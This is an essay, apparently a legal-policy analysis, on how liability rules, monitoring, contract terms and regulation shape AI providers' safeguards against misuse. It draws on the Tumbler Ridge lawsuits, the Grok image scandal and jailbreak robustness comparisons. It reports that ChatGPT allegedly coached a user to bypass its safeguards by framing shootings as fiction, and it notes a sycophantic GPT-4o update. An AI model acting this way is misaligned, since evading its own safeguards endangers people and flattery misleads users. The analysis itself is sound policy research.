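A provider can train its model to refuse questions about poison without learning who asks them. If it monitors conversations, it learns about particular people, and a plaintiff can later use what it learned as evidence that the provider knew of a danger. Monitoring can therefore reduce a provider's legal costs by preventing harm, but also increase them by leaving a record. The online service Prodigy had a similar problem in 1995, when a New York court ruled that moderating its message boards made it responsible for posts it had missed.

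### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company's software scans conversations for signs of danger. The software uses classifiers (programs trained to sort content into categories) and tools that match files against lists of known illegal material. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the classifiers check text, images and audio in real time.

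When the software flags a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no baseline for comparison, and the figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

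At least one referral seems to have worked as intended. A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. Police checked on the woman, whom a refusal from ChatGPT would not have warned, and arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

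### A right to monitor, but no duty

OpenAI's consumer terms let it decide whether to suspend a dangerous account. Its public statement that it notifies the police is a description of policy rather than a contract term, though it sounds firmer. A plaintiff could still cite the statement to show what OpenAI considered reasonable, and a state suing for deception could compare it with what the company did.

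Some business arrangements also limit how long the provider keeps prompts. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy for its developer interface was to keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and approved customers could have "zero data retention". A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but reviewers can't search three months of messages for a pattern. If someone is later hurt, the provider has less evidence to hand over.

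A term that denies any duty to monitor may help OpenAI against a user who says the company should have stepped in. But most people who sue over a missed warning never accepted the terms, so the legal risk of monitoring comes mainly from tort law.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

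Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it, but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for telling the police. Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the first account.

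The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the staff's advice (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Teachers, students and a principal who survived the attack accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

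The plaintiffs could not make these claims if OpenAI had never reviewed the account. Its monitoring also affects where they can sue. OpenAI argued that British Columbia was the better place for the case, and the individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California.

O'Leary's statement about the new criteria may do OpenAI less harm than it seems. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make such improvements. But that rule doesn't cover a warning staff gave before the attack.

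The conversations are also evidence, whether or not anyone at OpenAI read them at the time. OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, but on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they become public on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

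Some of the complaints about ChatGPT's part in the shooting concern hardening. CP24 cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If that is true, then even without knowing anything about her, OpenAI could have trained the model not to give such advice.

### When knowledge creates a duty to act

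American law generally requires more than knowledge of someone's violent plans to create a duty to warn the victim. The duty can arise, for example, if the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim, or if the defendant's own conduct helped create the danger.

The best-known special relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient is dangerous. The legislature later narrowed the duty to cases where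 the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, wants the court to extend the therapist's duty to OpenAI. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. In its November 18 motion to dismiss all 41 suits, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law, as McIntyre reports.

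That answer is correct about the statute, but it doesn't settle the matter, because courts have recognised special relationships outside therapy. Stacey can point out that OpenAI's reviewers, like a therapist, read what she said in confidence and had to judge whether she meant it. OpenAI can reply that its reviewers don't treat anyone, and that they judge strangers from text alone.

Stacey may also have to show that Van Rootselaar threatened someone identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but hadn't named one. He killed a child within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable target. The logs due for release may show whether Van Rootselaar ever named a person or the school.

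In the Florida State University case, the widow says OpenAI never flagged the gunman's conversations for review. The company can therefore say it didn't know his plans, and Law360 reports that it has. It would struggle to say the same about Tumbler Ridge, where its reviewers had read the account. If judges treat that difference as decisive, OpenAI will be worse off in the case where its monitoring worked better.

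A provider can also learn of a danger from the victim. The woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT sets out what she says the company knew in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026):

- In August 2025, OpenAI's safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The company upheld the ban on appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologised for the inconvenience.
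- On November 13, she sent OpenAI a notice naming him as her stalker and describing the fake psychological reports about her that he had produced with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but took no action that she could see.
- In January 2026, police arrested him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and on April 8 he won his release because the state had delayed moving him to a mental health facility.

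According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on April 8. That is hard to reconcile with the November notice, unless the company was referring to his release. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the account to stay blocked until a hearing on May 6.

The order was an emergency measure and didn't decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. But her case for a duty is stronger than Stacey's in one respect, because she was a named victim who had identified herself to OpenAI. She also argues that ChatGPT wrote the reports and encouraged his delusions, so her case doesn't rest only on OpenAI's failure to warn her. A provider can't avoid this kind of knowledge by turning off its classifiers, though it could make its reporting form hard to find.

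### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies in general from investigating the risks of their products. A company that investigates can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care. But the same record may help a plaintiff show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators require makers of many other dangerous products to test them anyway. He says AI developers face no comparable regime, which he finds particularly disturbing because society relies on those developers to discover the risks.

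The argument also applies to hardening, because a provider must find a weakness before fixing it, and its test results show that it knew. But once the weakness is fixed, the record mostly helps the provider. Monitoring keeps producing new flags, and each one requires a decision that may look badly wrong in hindsight.

Ramakrishnan's sharpest example compares hosting a model with publishing it for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a hosted model in a cyberattack, the provider's logs can help the victims prove that he used it. If he uses a downloaded copy, they may never be able to show which model he used. The need to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this because a jury can find the decision to publish careless in itself, whereas strict liability lacks this correction.

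One reply is that a company can't escape liability by choosing not to look for problems, because negligence law generally asks what a reasonable company would have known. Ramakrishnan himself quotes *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. A company has constructive knowledge of something if it should have known it. In some other areas of law, courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they strongly suspect something and deliberately avoid confirming it.

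This reply works well for a model's general weaknesses. Every provider knows that people use fictional stories to get past safeguards, so one that never tested for this couldn't claim to be surprised. The reply is weaker when the harm came from a particular user, because a plaintiff would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have picked this person out from millions of others, that reviewers would have acted, and that their action would have prevented the harm. If the provider kept no logs, the plaintiff may have little evidence for any of this. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it is usually lawful never to have collected it.

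A reporting duty triggered by knowledge needn't stop companies from looking. US federal law, for example, requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, and expressly doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, using a classifier from the child protection group Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. But hardly anyone would defend a company that didn't search, and it is much easier to recognise a known illegal image than to tell whether an angry message is part of a plan, so this example is weak evidence of how providers will treat threats of violence.

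Old flags may become a liability when standards change. In March 2026, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the Canadian police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). He later said the company would do so. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson didn't specifically confirm this when asked. Ramakrishnan's argument would explain such caution, since each case OpenAI reported late could show that it should have acted sooner. But OpenAI might also have been worried about users' privacy or the amount of work.

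Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. They could do the same to a developer that had not hired credible outside investigators. This would make ignorance more expensive, but he doubts it would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate, with government officials or independent experts checking that they do.

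### Privacy and false alarms

Providers can also be sued for monitoring too much. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action saying that OpenAI had misled them about how private their conversations were. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Clearer disclosure would answer a complaint about being misled, but it might also discourage people from confiding in the chatbot, and the provider would then lose business.

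The Canadian law professor Michael Geist wrote soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that forcing AI companies to report users would encourage corporate surveillance. Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that if the threshold for reporting is too low, users could face "police investigations or worse". The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but thinks the company should answer for whether it had a sound process and followed it.

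False alarms are a serious problem because so few users are dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. The software flags 60 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then report 40 of the dangerous users and only 1 percent of the innocent ones. The police still receive about 1,000 innocent names, or 25 for every dangerous one. If the provider lowers its threshold so that reviewers report 50 of the dangerous users and 5 percent of the innocent ones, it catches ten more dangerous people and reports another 4,000 innocent ones. (All these figures are invented.)

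A more flexible standard, like the one OpenAI adopted, should catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but it will probably also produce more mistakes of this kind. Geist wants companies to publish their standards and annual totals of disclosures to the police. According to Rijo, OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. They would be much more useful if they included the number of mistaken referrals.

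Appeals protect innocent users, but they can also restore access to dangerous ones. If the stalking victim's allegations are true, a dangerous man got his account back on appeal.

### How three liability rules compare

To see how the law affects a provider's choices, suppose that each of the 100 dangerous users in the same invented example would do $1 million of harm. Monitoring costs $5 million a year and stops the 40 users whom reviewers report. It misses 20 whom the software flagged but the reviewers misjudged, and 40 whom nobody noticed. A hardening programme costs $8 million and halves the harm in every group. The provider also loses 50 cents in reputation and sales for each dollar of harm, whether or not it is legally liable.

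The table shows the provider's total cost, in millions of dollars, under three rules: a blanket carve-out that binds everyone, full liability, and liability only with knowledge. The last has two versions, depending on whether courts count what the provider should have known as knowledge.

| Rule | No safeguards | Hardening only | Monitoring only | Both | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
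| Blanket carve-out | 50 | 33 | 35 | 28 | Both |
| Full liability | 150 | 83 | 95 | 58 | Both |
| Liable only for users it flagged | 50 | 33 | 55 | 38 | Hardening only |
| Liable for users it flagged or should have flagged | 110 | 63 | 55 | 38 | Both |

If the provider is liable only for users it flagged, monitoring makes it liable for those its reviewers misjudged, so it hardens the model but doesn't monitor its outputs. On these numbers, even a blanket carve-out works better, because monitoring adds no liability and the provider does both. But its incentive to monitor is weak, since adding monitoring to hardening saves it $5 million, compared with $25 million under full liability. If misuse didn't damage its reputation, the provider would pay for neither safeguard under either the blanket carve-out or the flagged-user rule.

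Real contracts can't produce the first row for violence against outsiders, because outsiders never agreed to them. In those cases, the incentive to monitor depends on which of the last two rows is closer to the law. If a court dismissed the Tumbler Ridge suits because OpenAI had no duty to warn, that would remove much of the legal penalty for monitoring. If courts held OpenAI liable in those suits because its staff had seen the danger, but excused it in Florida because nobody had looked, the law would be close to the third row.

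A provider that monitors anyway, perhaps because a government insists, could reduce its damages in the third row by reporting nearly everyone it flags. The table leaves out the harm this would do to innocent users. Once the provider has hardened its model, monitoring prevents another $20 million of harm for $5 million. If the 1,000 people it wrongly reports each lose more than $15,000 in legal fees, lost work and distress, monitoring does more harm than good. A fully liable provider would still choose to monitor, because the people it wrongly reports bear those losses.

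## What providers have done in practice, and what pushed them

Tests of real models show that providers with similar terms differ in how robust their models are, which suggests that prompt carve-outs don't decide how much providers harden their models. If they did, safeguards would also be strongest against the harms that providers still have to pay for, which is true for some kinds of misuse but not others.

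### Similar terms, unequal safeguards

Providers' contracts differ little. All six chatbot services that Pandit and colleagues studied made users liable for inputs and outputs. Henderson and Lemley report that all AI companies impose "moral" restrictions on how people use their models.

Models differ a great deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of government research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards it tested. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

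In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Davies described how long the institute's experts needed to break particular models.

| Comparison | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Latest models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

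Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and these are examples, not averages. The institute doesn't name the providers, so nobody can match its results to particular contracts. Other testers have named them:

- In January 2025, Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on several models with an automated attack. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86 percent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26 percent.
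- In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI found Anthropic's models easier to jailbreak than its own o3 and o4-mini, while Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with misuse.
- In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The American models it used for comparison answered 8 percent.
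- In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with a model) compared resistance to hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. A single attack worked about one time in 20 on Opus 4.5 and about one time in eight on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Providers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't show which is safest now. Some also come from companies with an interest in the result. But the gaps are large, and Cisco found one of the largest between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. OpenAI offered both under the same terms, so the terms can't explain why one complied more than three times as often as the other.

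The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation in robustness between systems to how much effort and money each company put into its defences, and to which systems it chose to protect. More capable models were not reliably safer, and in data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

The terms could still have reduced hardening at every provider, even though a clause they all use can't explain why one hardens more than another. The earlier numerical example shows how. The table gives spending on hardening, in millions of dollars, for a provider that loses nothing in reputation and sales (r = 0) and for one that loses a dollar for each dollar of harm (r = 1).

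| Provider's reputational loss | With standard terms (s = 0.24) | Without them (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| r = 1 | 25.2 | 27.1 |

The contract terms have nearly halved spending by the provider with no reputation to protect. Researchers who compare providers today might still conclude that contracts don't matter, because they see only the middle column, where one provider spends almost three times as much as the other under identical terms.

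Safeguards also vary in cost. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a set of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in automated tests, but raised the cost of running the model by almost a quarter. In January 2026 they described a version that raised it by only about 1 percent. A provider will adopt protection that cheap even if it expects to pay for little of the harm, so falling costs may matter more than any change to the contracts.

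### Copyright, self-harm and biological weapons

Copyright infringement is the clearest case of a harm that providers still pay for. OpenAI indemnifies its business customers against infringement claims, but not against claims over self-harm or other injuries. If this financial risk influences OpenAI's safeguards, they should be stronger against copying than against those other harms.

The Raine family alleges that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but did not end their son's conversations about suicide. According to Bloomberg Government, the family also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

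Even if it is, the reason may have nothing to do with contracts. Software can compare an output with a list of known songs or articles, but it is harder to tell whether a conversation about suicide comes from a novelist, a worried friend or someone in danger. The complaint weakens this explanation, though, because it describes a system that flagged 200 messages and so had evidently detected the subject.

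A better explanation is that cutting off a conversation about suicide can do harm that refusing to provide song lyrics doesn't. Someone who can't get a lyric from ChatGPT will look it up elsewhere, but a suicidal teenager whose chatbot suddenly stops answering might turn to his parents or lose the only place where he was talking about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could reasonably have hesitated to cut off such conversations. That doesn't explain why it would let the chatbot discuss suicide methods, which the family also alleges.

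OpenAI could have to pay for copying even without the indemnity, because copyright holders never accepted its terms and can sue it directly. Authors were already doing so before it announced the indemnity in November 2023. Such suits can affect safeguards. After music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, the company agreed in January 2025, with the court's approval, to keep its existing lyric filters and apply them to future models.

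The threat of copyright claims has not always led providers to build strict filters. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, users quickly made videos of famous cartoon characters. Rights holders complained, and within days Sam Altman promised to give them more control. OpenAI was willing to launch first and tighten the safeguards later, even though its contracts with users could not protect it from claims by film studios.

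Biological misuse fits the prediction worst. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it is among the most heavily defended areas. Most victims of an attack would be outsiders whom no contract binds, which gives providers some reason to defend against it. But fear of damages is a poor explanation for such strong defences, because an attack that killed thousands of people could lead to damages many times greater than a provider could pay.

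Providers had other reasons to defend against biological misuse. Anthropic switched on stricter biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its published safety policy required them once the company could no longer rule out a certain level of danger. The institute also suggests that misuse may be easier to block without harming honest customers in areas with few legitimate applications. Far fewer people need help with a dangerous pathogen than need medical advice.

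### The Grok images

In early 2026 xAI, whose chatbot Grok operates inside Elon Musk's social network X, publicly held its users responsible for misuse and then tightened its safeguards within two weeks.

Grok had weak protection to begin with. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month. xAI also advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator. By late December, X users were posting photographs of women, and some of children, and asking Grok to undress them. Grok published the results in its replies. Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate based on a sample.

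The company and the authorities then responded as follows:

- On January 4, X's safety account wrote that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This echoed a post by Musk the day before, according to PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026).
- On January 5, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, said it had contacted X urgently.
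- On January 9, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. The limit applied to Grok's replies on X, and free users could still make the images in other ways.
- On January 10 and 11, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.
- On January 12, Ofcom opened a formal investigation. X answered questions about it by repeating its statement about users, according to RNZ (2026).
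- On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation. X said the same day that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too.

Threatening users achieved little. An analysis reported by Bloomberg found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour on January 5 and 6, after both warnings. Many of those images may have been legal and therefore outside the warnings, but a safeguard in the model would have covered them.

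Pressure from regulators is a more convincing explanation for the change. Until at least January 12, X kept saying that users were responsible. It tightened its safeguards two days later, with two countries blocking Grok and a British investigation open. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. X's contract with its users doesn't protect it from a fine or a block.

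X also blocked some images only in countries where they were illegal. It would have had less reason to limit the block to those countries if it had acted purely out of concern for the people in the photographs or for its reputation. But the public outcry and the regulators' response came at the same time, and campaigners were also pressing Apple and Google to remove the app, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

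Private lawsuits probably mattered less at this stage. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on January 15, a day after the new restrictions, and the Tennessee teenagers sued in March. But St. Clair had said earlier in January that she was considering legal action, so xAI may have expected claims.

The changes were also incomplete. After the January restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused nearly the same prompts from Reuters. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

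Ofcom's case was still open when it last reported on October 14, and it had made no findings against X. It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, cited X as a company that "has changed", but he was talking about online safety in general. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

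### Reputation and business buyers

Bad publicity is most effective at getting a provider to change its product when the provider's own customers dislike how the product behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Users mocked it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, well before any of the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. Microsoft's 2002 security programme also followed years of customer complaints.

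Customers can also push providers away from hardening their models. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that the Raines blame for their son's death, with GPT-5. Many users missed the old model's warmth, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

For a provider that markets its model as permissive, r could even be negative, because a scandal might attract customers. Vergnolle argues that Grok lacked guardrails because the company put speed, "edginess" and market value first. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. If they are right, publicity weakened the incentive to harden Grok, and probably only an outside authority could restore it.

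Businesses that buy AI models have more reason to want robust ones, since they may have to pay for what their chatbots do. Anthropic has published a chart comparing how well its models and its rivals' resist hijacking. This suggests that providers compete on robustness, since a company wouldn't usually publish such a comparison unless it thought buyers cared. But buyers who worry about hijacked agents have much less reason to ask whether the provider's consumer chatbot would help someone poison her husband, and no public evidence shows that many of them ask.

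### Insurers

Insurers can encourage companies to take better precautions by charging lower premiums to those that do, but so far some have preferred to avoid covering AI risks. Standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk, available since January 2026, lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve their own AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions.

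An insurer that excludes AI claims doesn't charge a provider less for a better filter. Exclusions could still affect hardening indirectly by making customers' indemnities worth less to the provider. Suppose the hardware retailer has to reimburse OpenAI $300,000 for the neighbour's fire. The retailer can pay if its insurer covers the claim. But if the policy excludes AI and the retailer has only $100,000, OpenAI has to bear the other $200,000 despite its contract. Widespread exclusions would raise the provider's share of the losses a little, mainly where its customers are small firms.

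Business customers that can't insure their chatbots might also demand more from providers. A bank, for example, has good reason to ask OpenAI for an indemnity covering injuries, or to choose a provider that offers one. OpenAI's standard terms show no sign of such a change.

### Safety laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A provider can't avoid these duties by making users accept responsibility. But the law covers only risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so it gives a provider almost no new reason to prevent an individual poisoning or suicide. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size, and the law sets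 no minimum level of robustness.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is too early to tell how much either law has changed providers' behavior. Anthropic's stricter biological safeguards came before either set of duties took effect, so the duties can't have caused them. However, Anthropic could foresee the duties, since the EU had passed its act in 2024.

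Laws that rely on a company to assess its own risks can fail when the company overlooks or understates them. The EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to large online platforms, required X to identify and reduce the risks its service created. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, but she asks whether Europe needs new rules more than better enforcement of existing ones.

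Some policymakers also rely on contract terms as a safeguard. Henderson and Lemley describe how Meta, answering a US government consultation in 2024, pointed out that its Llama 2 policy prohibited certain high-risk uses. Anyone could download the model and remove its refusal training, so Meta had few other ways to prevent misuse. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to bind licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to label AI-made content. If regulators give providers credit for such terms, drafting them becomes a cheaper alternative to hardening models, for regulatory purposes as well as in court.

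### Changes after lawsuits

OpenAI responded to the Raine suit on the day the family filed it. In a post called "Helping people when they need it most", it said it hoped to improve how it blocked content and make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Government. It could hardly have planned these changes in a day, so it had either already begun the work or known that the suit was coming.

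A week later OpenAI announced parental controls, and released them on September 29, 2025. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set limits and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 and reported that its answers met the company's standards in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter rules to those who seemed to be under 18.

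The contract explanation fits these changes fairly well. OpenAI concentrated on teenagers, against whom its disclaimers are least likely to hold up. But children also attract the most political attention. In the seven weeks after the Raines sued, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about young users, the Federal Trade Commission questioned it and six other companies about chatbots and children, Adam's father testified in the Senate, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI would probably have done something about teenagers even if its terms had bound them all.

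OpenAI made this much progress with GPT-5's answers within months and without changing its terms, so it had probably been doing much less than was technically possible before then. Plaintiffs will argue that it could have done the work earlier. OpenAI can reply that it needed time to learn from doctors what a good answer was.

Character.AI went further and withdrew a service. Like Craigslist after FOSTA, it found this easier than making the service safe. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over her son's suicide, and it then added warnings and a separate model for teenagers. A judge let most of her case proceed in May 2025, and that November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

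The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. That comparison gives negligence law too much credit, since software vendors improved while paying very little to customers. But the responses of OpenAI and Character.AI suggest that a suit can affect a provider long before a verdict, through publicity, the cost of defending it and the prospect of many more. A liability cap does little to reduce any of these pressures, while an arbitration clause could reduce all of them if courts enforced it.

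### How to measure the effect of the terms

No published study appears to isolate the effect of contract terms on hardening. Providers adopted similar terms early, so researchers have hardly any providers without such terms for comparison. When safeguards changed, as with Grok and ChatGPT, several pressures changed at once.

A court ruling could help test whether OpenAI's terms have weakened its safeguards. If the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases decides that the company's disclaimers can't limit injury claims by adults, OpenAI's expected payments for adult users would rise. Its expected payments for minors would change little, because minors could probably get out of the terms anyway. If the terms had been weakening safeguards, protection for adults should then improve faster than protection for teenagers.

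Researchers would need to start before the ruling. Each month they could put the same set of dangerous requests about self-harm to ChatGPT from adult and teenage test accounts, along with harmless requests on similar subjects to check whether OpenAI was simply refusing more. They would need its permission, because it bans unsolicited safety testing. Invented results might look like this:

| Account | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change |
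|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Teenage | 8% | 6% | −2 points |

The 2-point fall for teenagers would reflect everything that affected both groups, such as better technology and general publicity. The remaining 6 points would be the estimated effect of losing the disclaimers.

The comparison would understate the effect if OpenAI improved the underlying model for everyone, because teenagers would benefit too. It would overstate the effect if the ruling drew attention to adult suicides in particular. Adding requests about harming other people would help, because the disclaimers never bound the victims of that harm. If harmful answers about poisoning a spouse fell as much as those about adult self-harm, that would suggest that publicity or better technology, rather than the loss of the disclaimers, caused both declines.

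## Laws and proposals that would change who pays for misuse

Lawmakers can change who pays for misuse before a court rules on OpenAI's disclaimers. The EU has passed a law that stops providers from using such terms against injured people, and some members of the US Congress want to do the same. Voiding the terms raises s, the provider's share of the harm in the earlier model. Other proposals would lower s by writing the carve-out into law, usually in return for some safety measure. Lawmakers could also leave s unchanged and require providers to buy insurance or follow safety rules.

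### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that first reach the EU market from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer must pay when a defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product whether or not the customer pays for it. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers, so the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service should matter much less in Europe.

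Article 15 forbids any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person. A $100 cap or a "sole risk" clause, like those in OpenAI's American terms, would be useless against a European user injured by a defective chatbot.

The directive also weakens the misuse defence when the victim is someone other than the user. If a defect and another person's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. In a case like Gates's under the new rules, OpenAI could not reduce his damages by pointing to his wife's crime. A manufacturer could reduce damages, perhaps to nothing, if the injured person was at fault, so the defence still works against users who harm themselves.

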